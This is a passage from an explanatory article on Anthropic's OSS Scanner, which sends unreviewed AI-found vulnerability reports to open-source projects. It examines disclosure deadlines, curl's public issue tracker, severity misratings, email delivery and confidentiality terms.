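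In March, Anthropic and six other organisations, including Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help maintainers triage and fix the incoming reports, according to the Atlantic Council. At the roughly $72 an hour implied by Contrast Security's example, that would buy about 174,000 hours of work. If each report takes two to eight hours, the money would cover between 22,000 and 87,000 reports, with nothing left for difficult fixes. That is far more than the 5,087 findings Anthropic has reported, but the grants are for open-source projects in general, which receive reports from many other sources. Even with funding, projects can't quickly find people who know their code.

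Pausing OSS Scanner is the only one of these measures that reduces both checking and fixing, because it stops new reports from arriving. It doesn't reduce the number of reports a project already has, and maintainers have to pause the scanner before the next bundle arrives. The second bundle reached curl while the team was preparing a release. A pause would have been useful then, but nobody had told the team when to expect the bundle. A pause also stops only Anthropic's reports, so other people could keep sending curl ten a day.

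## Deadlines, secrecy and channels for unreviewed reports

Anthropic sets no date for publishing OSS Scanner's unreviewed reports. Its reviewed reports come with a disclosure window, a fixed period in which maintainers can release a fix before Anthropic makes the flaw public. Without a window, maintainers who fall behind are under less pressure, but a report of a real flaw can go unaddressed indefinitely.

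### Why a deadline needs a confirmed flaw

People who find a vulnerability typically allow 90 days for a fix before they publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Keeping it secret indefinitely could leave a slow project's users exposed without their knowing. Sticking rigidly to the 90 days can also cause trouble, as it did in 2015, when Google and Microsoft fell out after Google published a vulnerability under such a rule.

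A deadline only makes sense if the flaw is real. If a report is wrong, maintainers would have to disprove it within 90 days or see a false claim about their software made public. A deadline on curl's first 45 reports would have applied to 40 that didn't describe vulnerabilities. Even among the 97 serious findings in Anthropic's own test, 12 were duplicates or invalid. Cornelißen, who is otherwise critical of the service, agrees that a deadline on unreviewed findings would be unfair.

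A finder can also confirm a flaw and still set no deadline. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, the company sends only validated reports and usually publishes them only with the maintainers' explicit agreement. OSS Scanner also leaves the timing to maintainers, but sends its reports without that validation.

### The exemption for OSS Scanner

At launch, an unreviewed finding had no deadline unless Anthropic later confirmed it by hand, which would start a 90-day window. Maintainers who had already had the report for a year would still get the full 90 days.

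Anthropic has since shortened the windows for its reviewed reports. It announced the change on 16 November in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, compares the old and new periods:

| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
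|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Medium or low severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| No reply, before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| From a patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Maintainers who are making progress on a fix can ask for another 14 days. For flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure or in the specification of an internet protocol, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with whoever has to fix them.

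The new periods don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, which Anthropic gives as an example. Zorz points out that the company didn't say what deadline applies to them instead. Presumably they still have no deadline, but it is unclear what happens if Anthropic confirms one of these findings next year. Suppose the scanner emails a serious finding in November 2026 and a reviewer confirms it on 1 February 2027. Under the launch rule, Anthropic could publish it on 2 May. If the new window applies and starts at confirmation, Anthropic could publish it on 3 March. Maintainers ought to know before January which rule will apply.

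Anthropic's reason for the shorter windows also makes the exemption look riskier. The company says that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months. The same reasoning applies to flaws that nobody has checked, which attackers are just as likely to find. From January, a serious flaw on the reviewed route will have a 30-day window, while the same flaw in an OSS Scanner bundle could stay open indefinitely.

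As Cornelißen warns, a real flaw buried in a stack of reports has no deadline and nobody following up on it, and the software's users never learn that it exists. Anthropic's confirmation would start the disclosure window, but the outside firms are so far behind that it may never come. The public ledger is unlikely to alert anyone either, because Anthropic names the project and type of bug only when a finding's disclosure window closes, and an unconfirmed finding has no window.

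How much this matters depends mostly on severity. If curl had ignored its first bundle for a year, five low-severity vulnerabilities would have stayed open, which would not have been serious. The greater risk is a critical flaw in a project whose maintainers have overestimated how many reports they can read. Anthropic could reduce that risk by having its firms check the enrolled projects' high and critical findings first. It could also send a reminder after a month listing the unanswered findings. These would not need to be validated first, because a reminder about a mistaken finding does no harm.

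Deadlines don't guarantee publication. In June, VulnCheck noted that 168 of Anthropic's findings were about to reach the 90-day limit and called this a test of whether the company would follow its own policy. Anthropic seems to have followed it only in part. In November, it acknowledged that it hadn't published some high and critical flaws whose deadlines had passed, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers, but it left users of the software without a warning for longer than the policy allowed.

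### Whether signing up satisfies Anthropic's own policy

OSS Scanner is hard to reconcile with the promises in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. In it, the company says that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding it sends. It also aims to "pace our submissions to what maintainers can actually absorb", and says it doesn't send large volumes to one project without first trying to agree on a pace.

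Sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them does not break Anthropic's promise about review. The word "generally" in that promise allows exceptions, and a maintainer's request is a reasonable basis for one. The purpose of review was to protect projects from false reports, and an informed maintainer can give up that protection.

Consent does much less to satisfy the promise about pace, because maintainers who enroll agree to receive reports but not to a number or a date. Anthropic enrolled curl and then sent 45 findings in one email without further discussion, so it is hard to say they had agreed on a pace. In its November post, Anthropic repeated its promise to settle on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. It also recommended OSS Scanner to maintainers as a way to cope with the shorter deadlines. A project already struggling with those deadlines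 would probably be worse off with a second stream of reports.

Maintainers can pause the service, but this is a crude way to control the pace because they get either all the findings or none. The service would come much closer to the policy if each project could set a limit, such as ten findings a month with the most serious first.

### curl's public tracker

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report any flaw they consider low or medium severity as an ordinary public issue on GitHub. Only high and critical flaws are still reported privately, on HackerOne. Someone who is unsure can start there, but if the maintainers decide that the flaw is minor, they close the private report, publish it and ask for a new one on GitHub. Public reporting is now the norm because, over the past few years, the maintainers could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

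The change was a response to overload. Stenberg admits handling a report in public takes just as much work, but he hopes more people will share it. Outsiders can help judge a report, work out when the flaw appeared, and look for similar mistakes before a release instead of after. Linux distributions, which package curl for their own users, can also pick up fixes sooner.

Curl's users bear the risk, because attackers can read the tracker too. Stenberg concedes that attackers get a "slightly longer window of opportunity" to use a flaw, which he calls unfortunate but unavoidable. The project limits the damage by keeping the worst flaws private.

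Attackers also hear about these flaws before most defenders do. Stenberg considers a flaw "public" as soon as somebody opens an issue, but "published" only when curl ships a release with the fix and sends the details to the CVE database. Security tools that rely on the database may therefore not flag a flaw for weeks. For the five vulnerabilities in curl's first bundle, the gap could be nearly five weeks, from 5 November, when the email arrived, to the release planned for 9 December. This seems acceptable for flaws that are very hard to exploit, but a project with more dangerous medium-severity flaws might reasonably decide otherwise.

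curl's rule also makes disclosure windows irrelevant for most of what OSS Scanner sends it. Once Stenberg has filed a finding in the tracker, Anthropic has nothing left to disclose.

### Why curl can't dismiss minor vulnerabilities

The curl team considered ignoring all low-severity vulnerabilities, which would have let them dismiss nearly all the scanner's reports, but the CVE programme's appeals process stopped them.

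curl issues the CVE numbers for its own software, but if it refuses one for an actual vulnerability, another organisation can issue it on appeal. Stenberg concludes that a vulnerability curl ignored would "come back to bite us nonetheless". An outsider's account of the flaw could also be worse than curl's own. curl refuses to use CVSS, a common scoring system for severity, because it thinks the scores are often wrong, but other organisations score curl's vulnerabilities anyway.

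Maintainers can still decide that a finding isn't a vulnerability, but they can't accept that it is one and then ignore it for being minor. They therefore had to judge each of the scanner's 44 "low" findings separately and couldn't dismiss them as a group.

### Reports by email

OSS Scanner's emails don't suit curl, which refuses vulnerability reports by email partly because its maintainers can't easily publish them. curl publishes every report, including the invalid ones, once it has dealt with it. An issue tracker keeps each finding, the discussion and the verdict on one page. When findings arrive as an emailed archive of text files, a maintainer has to copy them into the tracker to create that record.

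Email also suits conversation better than automated reports. When someone reports a flaw to curl privately, a member of the security team tells them that a human has seen the report, and the reporter can then help discuss and fix the flaw. With an automated email, maintainers have no reporter who has studied the bug and can answer questions, so the report has to contain everything they might ask about. This may partly explain why the scanner's reports are so long.

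Anthropic could instead file findings wherever each project wants them. For curl, that would mean filing low and medium findings on GitHub and the rest on HackerOne. Stenberg would not have had to copy the reports himself, but he could not have spread them over several days. The scanner's severity rating would also have determined which findings were public.

### When the severity label is wrong

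Under a rule like curl's, underrating a bug's severity can do much more harm than overrating it. If the scanner rates a minor bug as high, a few trusted people discuss it privately, notice the mistake and move it to the public tracker. If it rates a serious vulnerability as low and somebody files it in public, attackers can read about it before there is a fix, and nobody can undo the disclosure. If the issue includes the reproducer, attackers also get an input that triggers the flaw.

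Stenberg isn't very worried about this, because researchers practically never understate a problem. But people who report flaws usually want credit, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, and a model may not share that bias. In the severity comparison on Anthropic's dashboard, Claude rated 56 of 1,868 findings lower than the reviewing firm did. It rated roughly 430 of the 1,868 medium or low, so at most about 13% of those (56 of 430) could really have been high or critical. The true share is probably well below that, since the firm must have moved some of the 56 only from low to medium or from high to critical. It is still too high for a project to publish findings automatically based on the model's rating.

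It is safest for a maintainer to read each report before filing it, and to file it privately when in doubt. However, this returns to maintainers some of the work that public handling was supposed to spread among more people. The precaution would have changed nothing for curl's first bundle, because the maintainers rated none of its findings above low severity.

### Confidentiality, credit and leaving

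curl's rule appears to conflict with the agreement that enrolled projects accept. Under its terms, as Cornelißen describes them, the reports are Anthropic's confidential material and maintainers must keep them secret until they have fixed the flaw. Stenberg put curl's reports in a public tracker before there were fixes. Anthropic can remove a project whenever it likes, but it sent curl a second bundle a month later, so it evidently tolerates this. A more cautious project might take the terms literally and not ask outside volunteers for help. Taken literally, they also never release a report that is wrong, since there is no flaw to fix, and those are the reports that outsiders would need to see in order to check the scanner's accuracy. Anthropic could solve both problems by letting maintainers decide when to publish.

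Secrecy matters most for serious findings. An open-source project's code is already public, so the sensitive information is the list of unfixed flaws and their reproducers. Copies are stored in Anthropic's database and in the mailbox of whoever gave a contact address. Anyone who broke into that mailbox would get all of it at once. HackerOne is safer for curl's worst flaws because only a small group can open them there.

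When a maintainer files the scanner's findings by hand, the tracker lists the maintainer as the submitter, which can hide where the findings came from. Anthropic promises to label AI findings in its own reports and to mark where a suggested patch came from. OpenAI has its discoveries credited to its security research team and its AI agent, Aardvark. curl's advisories credit everyone who contributed and link to the original report. If every enrolled project did this, outsiders could count how many published vulnerabilities OSS Scanner has led to, which Anthropic's combined totals don't show. curl's public verdicts also give Anthropic useful feedback, because they record which findings the maintainers rejected and often why.

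Pausing or leaving the service stops new bundles but doesn't fix the flaws reported in old ones, and Anthropic might still confirm one of those flaws and start a disclosure window. Maintainers who leave because they have too many reports therefore still need to review the ones they already have, or at least those rated high or critical.
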